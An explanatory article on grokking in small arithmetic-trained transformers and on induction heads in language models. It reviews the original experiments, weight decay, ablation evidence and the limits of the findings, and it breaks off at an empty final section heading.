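# Grokking and induction heads: what the experiments showed and how far the findings extend

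## Memorising, generalising and learning from context

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to solve other examples only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, observed this in a small network trained on tables of arithmetic. An induction head is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described such heads in two-layer models. A few months later Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that they might account for most of what large models learn from a prompt.

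The experiments behind both findings covered only some kinds of neural network, though people often cite the findings as facts about neural networks in general. The network in *Grokking* had two layers and about 400,000 weights. The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed had at most two layers and lacked one of the two main parts of an ordinary transformer, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, has 96 layers. Olsson and colleagues did study models of up to 13 billion weights, but they rated their evidence for the large ones as mainly correlational. To judge what the experiments showed and how much of it applies to other models, readers need some background on training, transformers and how researchers measure learning from a prompt.

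### Fitting the examples and learning the rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a network that chooses among options, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a blind guess among 97 options gives 4.57.

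The program then computes the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a weight of 2, a gradient of 3 and a learning rate of 0.001, the new weight is 1.997.

Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. It is the share of examples on which the network's most probable answer is correct. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.3 while a wrong answer stays at 0.4, the loss falls a great deal but the accuracy does not change. An accuracy curve can therefore stay flat while the network is changing.

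A network can do well on its training examples without having learned anything it can apply elsewhere. Researchers therefore test it on examples kept out of training, called held-out data. Power and colleagues could do this unusually cleanly because their datasets were complete tables. One was the 9,409-entry table for addition modulo 97, in which the count returns to zero after 96, so 95 + 5 = 3. They trained on a random fraction of the entries and tested on the rest.

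A network can fit the training entries by storing each answer separately, like a lookup table, or by computing the answers with a procedure that also works for the missing entries. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, distinguish the two by loss. A memorising solution has a training loss about as low as the true rule's but a far higher loss over all possible inputs, while a generalising solution matches the true rule on both. Many solutions that fit the training data do not generalise, so training loss alone is not enough to identify those that do. This failure to generalise, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on held-out ones, is called overfitting.

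It is well established that networks can memorise their training data outright. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels of a set of images with random ones, so that there was no rule to find. Standard networks still reached zero training error, but did no better than chance on test images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels make the same predictions on the training images but substantially different ones on new images, so the training data leave largely open how such a network will classify new images.

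Something other than the training examples must then favour the generalising solution when one appears. One candidate is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Power and colleagues used it in most of their runs, through an optimiser (the program that computes the steps) with the name AdamW. As *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) writes the rule, AdamW multiplies each weight by

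1 − (learning rate × decay coefficient)

and then subtracts the step that the gradient calls for. Power and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.001 and the decay coefficient to 1, which gives a factor of 0.999. If the gradient did not push back, a weight would fall to about 37% of its size in a thousand steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical coefficient for training large language models; at the same learning rate, the weight would keep about 90% of its size. Most of the grokking runs thus used a much stronger pull than language models normally get.

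An older method adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, showed that the two methods differ under optimisers that rescale each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients. With these optimisers, the penalty has less effect on weights with large gradients, whereas AdamW's decay shrinks all weights at the same rate.

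The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Weight decay keeps reducing the norm after the network has fitted its examples, when the loss has little further effect on the weights. Several proposed explanations of grokking therefore involve the norm, although Bertolotti and Cazzola also report experiments that contradict them.

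What a training experiment can show depends partly on how many random seeds and checkpoints it uses. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A result from one seed may be an accident of that seed, so Power and colleagues repeated each experiment with three seeds, and one set of experiments with seven. Olsson and colleagues had one training run per model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and researchers can examine how a network develops only at the checkpoints they have. Olsson and colleagues had 200 for each small model but 14 or 15 for each large one. The large models' checkpoints were mostly spaced so that the number of training steps doubled from one to the next, and at that spacing an abrupt change and a fairly gradual one can look alike.

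### Inside a transformer

The network in *Grokking* was a transformer, as modern language models are. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. In the arithmetic experiments, each number and each sign was a token. For each position in the sequence, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Elhage and colleagues describe the computation as a series of additions to a running vector, the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector, which starts the stream at that position. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, which each read from the stream and add their result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Since the layers only add, whatever an early layer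 writes remains available to later ones unless one of them cancels it out.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and independently of one another. A head works as follows:

1. From the stream at each position it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. To update one position, it compares the query there with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by taking dot products. A close match gives a high score.
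3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The head averages the values with these weights, transforms the result once more and adds it to the stream at the position it is updating.

Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what information moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. A head in the second layer can also compute its keys from the output of a head in the first layer, and the induction head depends on such a pairing.

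Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the stream at each position without moving information between positions. Elhage and colleagues removed them from their models because they had made much less progress in understanding MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of the work. Leaving them out makes the findings harder to apply to larger models. In an attention-only model, all information from earlier tokens comes through the heads, roughly as a sum of their separate contributions. In an ordinary transformer, it can also come from interactions between heads and MLP layers, which are harder to trace.

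### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of material in the prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. Unlike what a model learns in training, what it takes from the prompt is lost once the prompt is gone. Researchers use the term for two quantities, which they measure on different kinds of text.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of prompts a model answers correctly when each prompt demonstrates the task with a few examples. A prompt might list "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Egypt: Cairo", and end with "Kenya:", for which the correct answer is "Nairobi". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ten example pairs and one query per prompt, with 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks.

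The measure became prominent with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues compared prompts with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The examples account for only about seven points of the 71.2% few-shot accuracy, since the model answered most of the questions without any. A gain from examples also does not prove that the model has learned a new task. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns the task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

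Token-loss difference uses ordinary text and no particular task. Later tokens in a document are usually easier to predict than earlier ones, because the model has more preceding text to use. The measure is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many documents. If a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats, which means that the right token gets about one and a half times the probability at the later position. Olsson and colleagues reversed the subtraction and called the result the in-context learning score. In their models of more than one layer, the difference was under 0.15 nats early in training and settled at about 0.4.

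They acknowledge that they chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but found that other choices gave similar results. The measure also leaves out whatever happens before the 50th token. Large models predict better than small ones throughout a document, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-weight model therefore got roughly the same score, although they are not equally good at using a prompt.

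These are different quantities, so a result about one does not establish the same result for the other. A model can lower its loss late in a document by repeating a character's surname correctly, but that is little evidence that it can infer a task from ten examples. Olsson and colleagues knew this and chose the token-loss measure because it did not depend on a choice of tasks. They also expected it to correlate, on average, with performance on specific tasks. Yin and Steinhardt later measured both in the same models and concluded that they capture "two very different things". Much of the disagreement over induction heads comes from using the term "in-context learning" for both.

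### Ablation, and why timing is weaker evidence

Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form during the same stretch of training in which the token-loss difference rises. The heads may cause the rise, but many things change at once in a network under training, and a third change could cause both. Olsson and colleagues name a plausible one themselves: the model may at that point acquire the general ability to combine layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use earlier text. Finding the same timing in more models would not rule this out, since the common cause would be at work in each of them.

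An intervention gives better evidence, because the experimenter changes one thing and measures what follows. The most common intervention in this field is ablation, in which researchers disable a component of a trained model and measure what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues liken it to a knockout experiment in genetics. If the token-loss difference shrinks sharply when they disable the induction heads, but not when they disable other heads, then the trained model depends on the induction heads, regardless of what else formed at the same time.

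The results depend partly on how a head is removed. The simplest method replaces its output with zeros, but this can give later layers input unlike any they received in training, which may itself cause some of the damage. Yin and Steinhardt therefore replaced the output with its average over their tasks. They also disabled randomly chosen heads for comparison, since removing any large number of heads does some harm. Olsson and colleagues mostly reported a version in which they set one head's output to zero but forced all later heads to attend to the same positions as before. This isolates the head's direct contribution, but it would make a head look unimportant if its main role were to help later heads find the right position.

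Ablation can mislead in other ways too. If two heads do similar work, disabling either one may change little, so both will seem dispensable. If heads of one type also tend to do the work of another type, disabling them removes both kinds of work, and the experimenter may attribute the effect to the wrong one. The score used to measure in-context learning can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most of the heads that were not induction heads increased this score, even though the model got worse. Their explanation is that the damage impairs ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for the model to recover from the context.

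The best evidence, which comes from disabling each head in turn (ablation), is also the hardest to get for the largest models. A larger model has more heads to test and needs more compute for each test. Olsson and colleagues estimated that the total compute grows as the number of weights to the power 1.33, a roughly ten-thousandfold increase from their smallest full-scale model, with 13 million weights, to their largest, with 13 billion. They ran ablations only on their small models.

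## The original grokking experiments

Power and colleagues used a network small enough to train quickly on a single graphics processor, so it was practical to let a run continue far beyond the point where it seemed finished. They first did so by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers, and left some runs going for days rather than hours. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team's leader, Alethea Power, says they "got lucky" because a colleague had gone on vacation without stopping the training. After the extra training, the network could solve sums that were not in its training data.

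The January 2022 paper followed up this accident with controlled experiments. Popular accounts usually report the surprising result but omit the conditions under which it occurred.

### Filling in a table

Each experiment used the complete table of one binary operation, a rule that takes two elements and gives a third. The paper's appendix lists twelve operations, nine of which are arithmetic modulo 97: addition, subtraction, division, five polynomials such as x² + y², and a mixed rule that divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even.

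The other three work on S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The simplest is composition, where the answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one rearrangement and then another. Its table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

The network received each equation as five tokens: the first element, a sign for the operation, the second element, an equals sign and the answer. Only the answer counted towards loss and accuracy. The tokens had no internal structure, so the input did not show that 12 and 13 are neighbours, or which objects a permutation moves. The network could learn what a symbol stood for only from the equations it appeared in. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle.

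Some operations that look different are therefore the same problem for the network. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two powers of 5 means adding their exponents, which return to zero after 95. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 97 is thus addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Division corresponds to subtraction in the same way, and in the experiments division and subtraction needed about the same amount of training data.

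The two-layer transformer had four attention heads per layer and a width of 128, so its residual stream held 128 numbers at each position. It had roughly 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. That is about 28 weights for every entry in the largest table, so the network had ample capacity to memorise.

### The division run

The paper's best-known graph shows division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 3/2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. Division by zero has no answer, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random 4,656 of them, or half.

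Training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only at about step 1,000,000. With batches of 512 equations, the size used in most of the experiments, the network needed at most 110 passes through its training data to fit that data and about 110,000 to solve the rest of the table.

The held-out loss rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000, then began to fall. The common practice of stopping training when held-out loss starts to rise would have ended this run soon after step 100.

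According to the paper's text, the improvement began at 1,000 times the number of steps needed to fit the training data. The figures in the graph's caption fit that ratio better for the end of the improvement. They also imply that the improvement took up most of the run, so generalisation came very late but was spread over hundreds of thousands of steps.

For the division run, Power and colleagues used Adam without weight decay and allowed a million steps, "for emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". Most of their other experiments used AdamW and stopped after 100,000 steps. With that limit, the division run would have ended with almost no generalisation. Its delay of nearly a million steps is therefore weak evidence of how long grokking usually takes.

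The division run also shows that grokking can occur without weight decay, a form of regularisation. Quanta Magazine's account, that a model eventually settles on the generalising solution if training includes regularisation, fits much of the later work better than it fits this run.

### Less data, longer delay

Late generalisation appeared in all the operations that the network could learn, mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network generalised within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and held-out curves tended to track each other more closely. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained on only 20% of the addition table because, they note, networks trained on larger fractions generalise without the characteristic delay.

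Power and colleagues studied the effect of training set size most closely for composition in S5, with seven random seeds and a limit of 500,000 steps. They recorded the median number of steps until held-out accuracy first reached 99%. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table (144 equations) raised that median by 40–50%. These increases compound, so at that rate, shrinking the training set from 30% of the table to 25% makes generalisation take five to eight times as long.

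The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and generally fell as the training set shrank. The gap between fitting and generalisation widened almost entirely because generalisation came later.

In most learning problems, a network trained on less data ends up less accurate on new examples, however long it trains. In these experiments, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of dataset sizes, but smaller datasets required longer training, so extra computation made up for missing data. Power and colleagues left it to future work to test whether this would happen with other kinds of data.

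The fraction of the table needed for grokking varies with the operation and the modulus. Symmetric operations such as x + y, where order doesn't matter, tended to need less data than closely related ones such as x − y. Power and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the transformer, which can learn a symmetric rule by ignoring the positions of its inputs. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that the minimum fraction also falls as the modulus gets larger.

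### Weight decay, noise and the learning rate

Power and colleagues trained networks on S5 composition with nine variants of the training procedure, each for 100,000 steps, to find out what helps a network generalise. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most of the other variants. The experiment measured how much data a network needed to generalise within a fixed number of steps. It did not directly measure the length of the delay before generalisation, though the two are related, since more data also shortened the delay.

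One variant of weight decay pulled the weights towards their random starting values instead of zero, which also helped, but less. The paper concludes that a preference for small weights explains part, but not all, of the benefit of weight decay. Adding noise to the training steps or the weights also helped. Some generalisation occurred even without weight decay or noise, provided the training set covered a large share of the table.

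These results may explain why the division run took so long to generalize from half the table. If division resembles S5, removing weight decay would have considerably raised the minimum amount of data needed to generalize, and half the table may have been close to that minimum.

The learning rate had to be within a range of about one order of magnitude for the networks to generalise well. Poor settings severely limited generalisation, but training accuracy still reached 100% within 1,000 to 10,000 steps with every variant.

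Manir and Rupa later showed that the strength of weight decay matters as well. They trained multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of MLP layers) on addition modulo 97, using three seeds per setting and up to 400,000 steps:

| Decay coefficient | Outcome | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | fitted the training data, never generalised | – |
| 0.0001 | all three runs generalised | 220,000 |
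| 0.001 | all three runs generalised | about 25,000 |
| 0.002 | did not fit the training data | – |

Doubling the best value was enough to prevent learning altogether. Their transformers, trained with AdamW, generalised over a much wider range. Every run generalised with weight decay coefficients from 0.1 to 5, and none did at 0.01. The result at 0.01 is consistent with the division run without weight decay, which would also have counted as a failure, or at best as incomplete, after 400,000 steps.

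### Operations the network did not learn

Power and colleagues saw no generalisation for some operations. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training equations but never learned to predict the rest of the table, even when trained on 95% of it. The test data in each experiment were the missing entries of the same table, so *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, overstates the result when it says that the network came to predict patterns "in all types of test data".

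These runs stopped after 100,000 steps, a tenth of what the division run was allowed, so on their own they cannot distinguish an operation that the network is unable to learn from one that it learns very slowly. Later work suggests that more than patience is missing. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that the limitation persists across architectures and training strategies, and proposes a rule for which operations networks can learn. They should reach 100% held-out accuracy on any operation of the form

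h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) modulo p

where p is a prime and g₁, g₂ and h are functions of a single number. In words, the operation transforms each input separately, adds the results and transforms the sum. For x² + y², both g functions square their input and h changes nothing. Multiplication of nonzero numbers fits because it amounts to adding exponents. An operation such as x³ + xy² + y mixes the inputs in a way that this form does not capture.

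*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) offers some support for the rule. Its transformers easily grokked (a + b)³ and (a + b)⁴, which both fit the form, with h as the cube or the fourth power. But the rule is still a hypothesis, with experimental support but no proof, and it cannot account for every operation that networks learn. Power and colleagues' network learned a mixed operation that does not fit the form, dividing for odd y and subtracting for even y.

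Limited capacity does not explain the failures either. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* also describes how to set the weights by hand so that a network combining several smaller ones can compute any modular polynomial, if it is wide enough. Ordinary training of standard networks has not produced such solutions.

### What the paper claimed and what it conjectured

Power and colleagues worded their four main claims carefully, and their experiments support all of them. They claimed that networks can fill in the missing entries of a variety of tables, that held-out accuracy "sometimes" begins to rise long after severe overfitting, that smaller training sets require more training, and that weight decay is particularly effective on these tasks.

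They also tested how much the network could memorise while still learning a rule. Before training, they replaced the answers to some training equations with random answers from other equations. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on generalisation. So a network could learn the rule together with a long list of exceptions. But Quanta Magazine describes a later experiment at the University of Maryland in which a simple network, once it had grokked, gave the right answers even to equations that had wrong ones in its training data.

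Power and colleagues also offer some conjectures. One is that the randomness of training drives the network towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little, and that these generalise better. As a preliminary test, they trained many networks on S5 composition until about half had high held-out accuracy. Accuracy and sharpness (the opposite of flatness) had a rank correlation of about −0.80, so flatter networks tended to generalise better. They called this result suggestive, but it comes from one dataset and does not establish that flatness causes generalisation. The paper also contains pictures in which the numbers of modular addition lie on a circle, but it does not identify the algorithm the network uses.

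Power and colleagues' broadest conjecture is that the phenomena are "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they do not depend on the type of network. But all their experiments used the same small transformer, with minor variations such as added noise, so Quanta Magazine is wrong to report that the team verified the result on different networks.

Later research has largely supported their belief, at least about whether grokking occurs. Bertolotti and Cazzola list reports of grokking in multilayer perceptrons, convolutional and recurrent networks, and even linear models. Manir and Rupa compared two architectures on modular addition and found mean delays of 45,600 steps for four-layer perceptrons and 50,800 for one-layer transformers, and all ten runs generalised. When each type used its best weight decay, the perceptrons took 26,800 steps and the transformers still took 50,800, though the transformers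 varied widely from seed to seed. Manir and Rupa's abstract also states that four-layer perceptrons consistently fail to grok, but those failures came from narrower networks with stronger weight decay, which never fitted their training data.

The type of data may matter even though the type of network matters little. Power and colleagues tested only complete tables of exact rules, and they wrote that the effects are much more pronounced there than on data from the natural world.

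## The original induction-head experiments

Power and colleagues knew that their network had learned modular addition, but not how it computed the sums. Research on induction heads instead began with an algorithm, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out from the weights of a very small language model. Olsson and colleagues, largely the same team, then investigated how much of larger models' behaviour the algorithm explains.

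### The circuit, step by step

Induction heads take their name from inductive reasoning, in which a person who has seen B follow A expects B the next time A appears. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Stone sang and Ada", each word is one token, and the model has to predict the sixth token.

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. At "Stone", the stream now holds a record that the preceding token was "Ada".
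2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query at the last position from the current token, "Ada".
3. It computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head has left, so the key at "Stone" represents "Ada".
4. The query matches that key best, and the head attends mainly to "Stone".
5. The value at that position carries the token "Stone" itself. The head adds it to the stream at the last position, which raises the score of "Stone" as the next token.

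| Position | Token | Preceding token (used for the key) | Matches the query "Ada"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | – | no |
| 2 | Stone | Ada | yes |
| 3 | sang | Stone | no |
| 4 | and | sang | no |
| 5 | Ada | and | no |

The head copies the word "Stone" but does not use it for matching. The rule therefore works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to a special token at the start and does almost nothing.

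Elhage and colleagues call this pairing K-composition because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism that produces the same behaviour. In this mechanism, the earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position, 1, to the current token. The later head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 2. This requires a model that writes positions into the residual stream, which Anthropic's models did not do.

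### Why one-layer models did not form it

An attention head computes each score from what the stream holds at two positions, the current one and an earlier one. In a one-layer model, the stream at "Stone" holds only "Stone" when the heads read it, with no information that "Ada" came before. A head could attend from the second "Ada" to the first, but it could copy only "Ada" from there. An earlier component has to combine information about the two neighbouring tokens, and a standard one-layer model has no such component.

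Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models learn cruder rules called skip-trigrams, which have the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely. A single head stores many such rules. A and B together determine how strongly the head attends to A, but A alone determines which tokens it then promotes. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

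One-layer models can copy from the context. By the team's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mainly copying heads, which raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. But these heads attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in ordinary text, so they depend on word statistics learned in training. An induction head instead uses the token that followed the current one earlier in the same text.

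### Reading the circuit from the weights

The evidence for the algorithm in two-layer models is unusually direct. In the model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads did not combine with any other. The only substantial connection between the layers was K-composition linking one first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, to several second-layer heads.

The team tested those second-layer heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Such a sequence resembles nothing in the training data, so familiar word pairs don't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repetition.

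Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. Multiplying a head's matrices together gives one matrix that shows how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token, and another that shows which tokens match each other. If the theory is right, tokens should on average raise their own scores in the first matrix and match themselves in the second. Positive eigenvalues are a sign of this, since each one marks a combination of tokens that reinforces itself. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. The researchers note that this is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

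Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, then tested how completely the simple algorithm describes the heads. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Redwood's Adam Scherlis reports replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measuring how much of the damage from removing a head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches or to the start token avoided about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens added another 10%. The algorithm describes most of what an induction head does in a two-layer model, but it doesn't account for about a quarter of the head's benefit.

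### Thirty-four models and a definition by behaviour

A large model has too many interacting parts for this kind of analysis, especially if it has MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore gathered indirect evidence from 34 models, each trained once. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with MLP layers and half without. Six were full-scale models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The others were small models trained only on books, and models with a modified form of attention.

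They also needed a way to recognise induction heads without reading the weights, and so defined them by two behaviours on repeated random tokens:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- **Copying:** the head raises the score of the token it attends to.

To measure prefix matching, the researchers repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times. A head's prefix-matching score was the average share of its attention on tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A head that put all its attention there would score 1. Actual scores fell on a continuum, with some far above chance. In the small attention-only models, the scores agreed well with analysis of the weights.

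Because induction heads are defined by their behaviour, researchers can look for them in any transformer. Tom Lieberum used the definition to find likely induction heads in two publicly available models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. However, the definition does not establish how a head works, and heads that meet it may also do other things, a possibility that Olsson and colleagues use later in their argument.

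They offer six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they mean the token-loss difference.

### Everything changes in the same window

The timing argument is based on comparing several measurements over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4 within a short window, then stayed there. Olsson and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the final difference to this window.

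Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. Learning also sped up briefly, so the loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, steepened and formed a bump. The loss averages over many thousands of tokens, so a change visible in it must affect a large share of predictions. The one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call the transition a phase change and compare it to ice melting.

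The researchers also looked at which predictions changed. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it reappeared. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both changes. The researchers offer this single passage only as an illustration.

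The paper places the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for large models, but its description of the small models gives about 1 to 3 billion. The difference matters because the paper reports, as one of its checks, that no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the phase change. In the small models, the learning rate stopped rising at 1.5 billion tokens, which is within the second range, and weight decay was cut at about 5 billion, which is at the end of the first. A better reason to discount the schedule is that the small one-layer models were trained on the same schedule and showed no phase change. The small models trained only on books also showed the phase change, so it does not depend on one particular dataset.

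The timing is much less precise for the full-scale models. Based on the researchers' figures, the relevant checkpoints for the four smaller models fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence is less surprising with only about 15 checkpoints. They also warn that the mechanism may change after the window even if the score stays constant. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving throughout training, so a gain of 0.4 nats over that token probably becomes harder, and other mechanisms may help. Their case is therefore stronger for the moment of the phase change than for fully trained models.

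### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer only because its keys must contain information about the preceding token. They supplied that information directly by mixing each key with the one before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and kⱼ₋₁ is the key one position earlier. Each head learns its own number α in training, and the function σ converts α into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 0.2, the key at "Stone" is one-fifth "Stone" and four-fifths "Ada". A query for "Ada" then matches that key, so a single layer is enough for induction.

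If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the phase change, and deeper ones might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while the ordinary one-layer model did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. The paper's main text extends the second result to "two-layer and larger models", but its description of the experiment covers only one- and two-layer models.

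The main rival explanation is that a general ability to combine layers causes both the induction heads and the rise in in-context learning. The one-layer result shows that the rise does not require combining attention layers, since the model had only one. In an ordinary deep model, though, mechanisms other than induction could still form during the same transition. Smeared keys also give each head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which may help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, but that in larger models they may not account for all of it.

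### Disabling the heads

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation by far their strongest evidence for the models in which they tested it. They disabled the heads of their small models one at a time at successive checkpoints, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations, and measured the effect on 10,000 stretches of text. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

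They also tested whether disabling a head would undo the phase change. For each model, they measured how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens had changed over the window, and compared these changes with those caused by disabling each head. Disabling induction heads tended to reverse the changes from the window.

Two heads were exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head emerged late in training, and disabling it also had an effect that resembled reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from the others. Olsson and colleagues list both as unexplained.

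"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" draws a firm conclusion for attention-only models but calls the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs. In models with MLP layers, the heads' contributions are no longer additive. An MLP layer might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either, in which case removing one would understate its importance. Removing a head might also shift the MLP's input enough to disrupt it, even if the head had no meaningful role. The paper includes no ablations of the full-scale models. Other researchers have since disabled induction heads in larger models, mostly to measure the effect on few-shot accuracy.

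### Heads that copy more than tokens

Literal copying cannot explain most of what people find impressive about in-context learning, so the hypothesis requires induction heads to do something more general. They must find an earlier A* that resembles the current A, look at the B* that followed it, and promote a B that resembles B*. Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model and described three. All three pass the test on random tokens, though to different degrees. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much more a head promotes the token it attends to than other tokens.

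| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head worked on a sentence given in English, French and German. As the model read the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning came next, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. It did not always directly make the correct translation more likely. The researchers suspect that later layers process its output further.

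For the pattern-matching head, the researchers made up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit, which gives four categories. To label a new line correctly, the head had to attend to earlier lines of the same category, even if they shared no words with it. About 65% of its attention went to the correct positions, compared with about 25% for a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines.

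These examples show that a head can meet the narrow definition and also do something closer to learning a task from examples. They do not show how common this is, since the model has 1,600 heads and the researchers picked out three. No one disabled the three heads to see whether the model's translations or labels got worse. Olsson and colleagues therefore claim only that the argument is plausible.

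### From mechanism to large models

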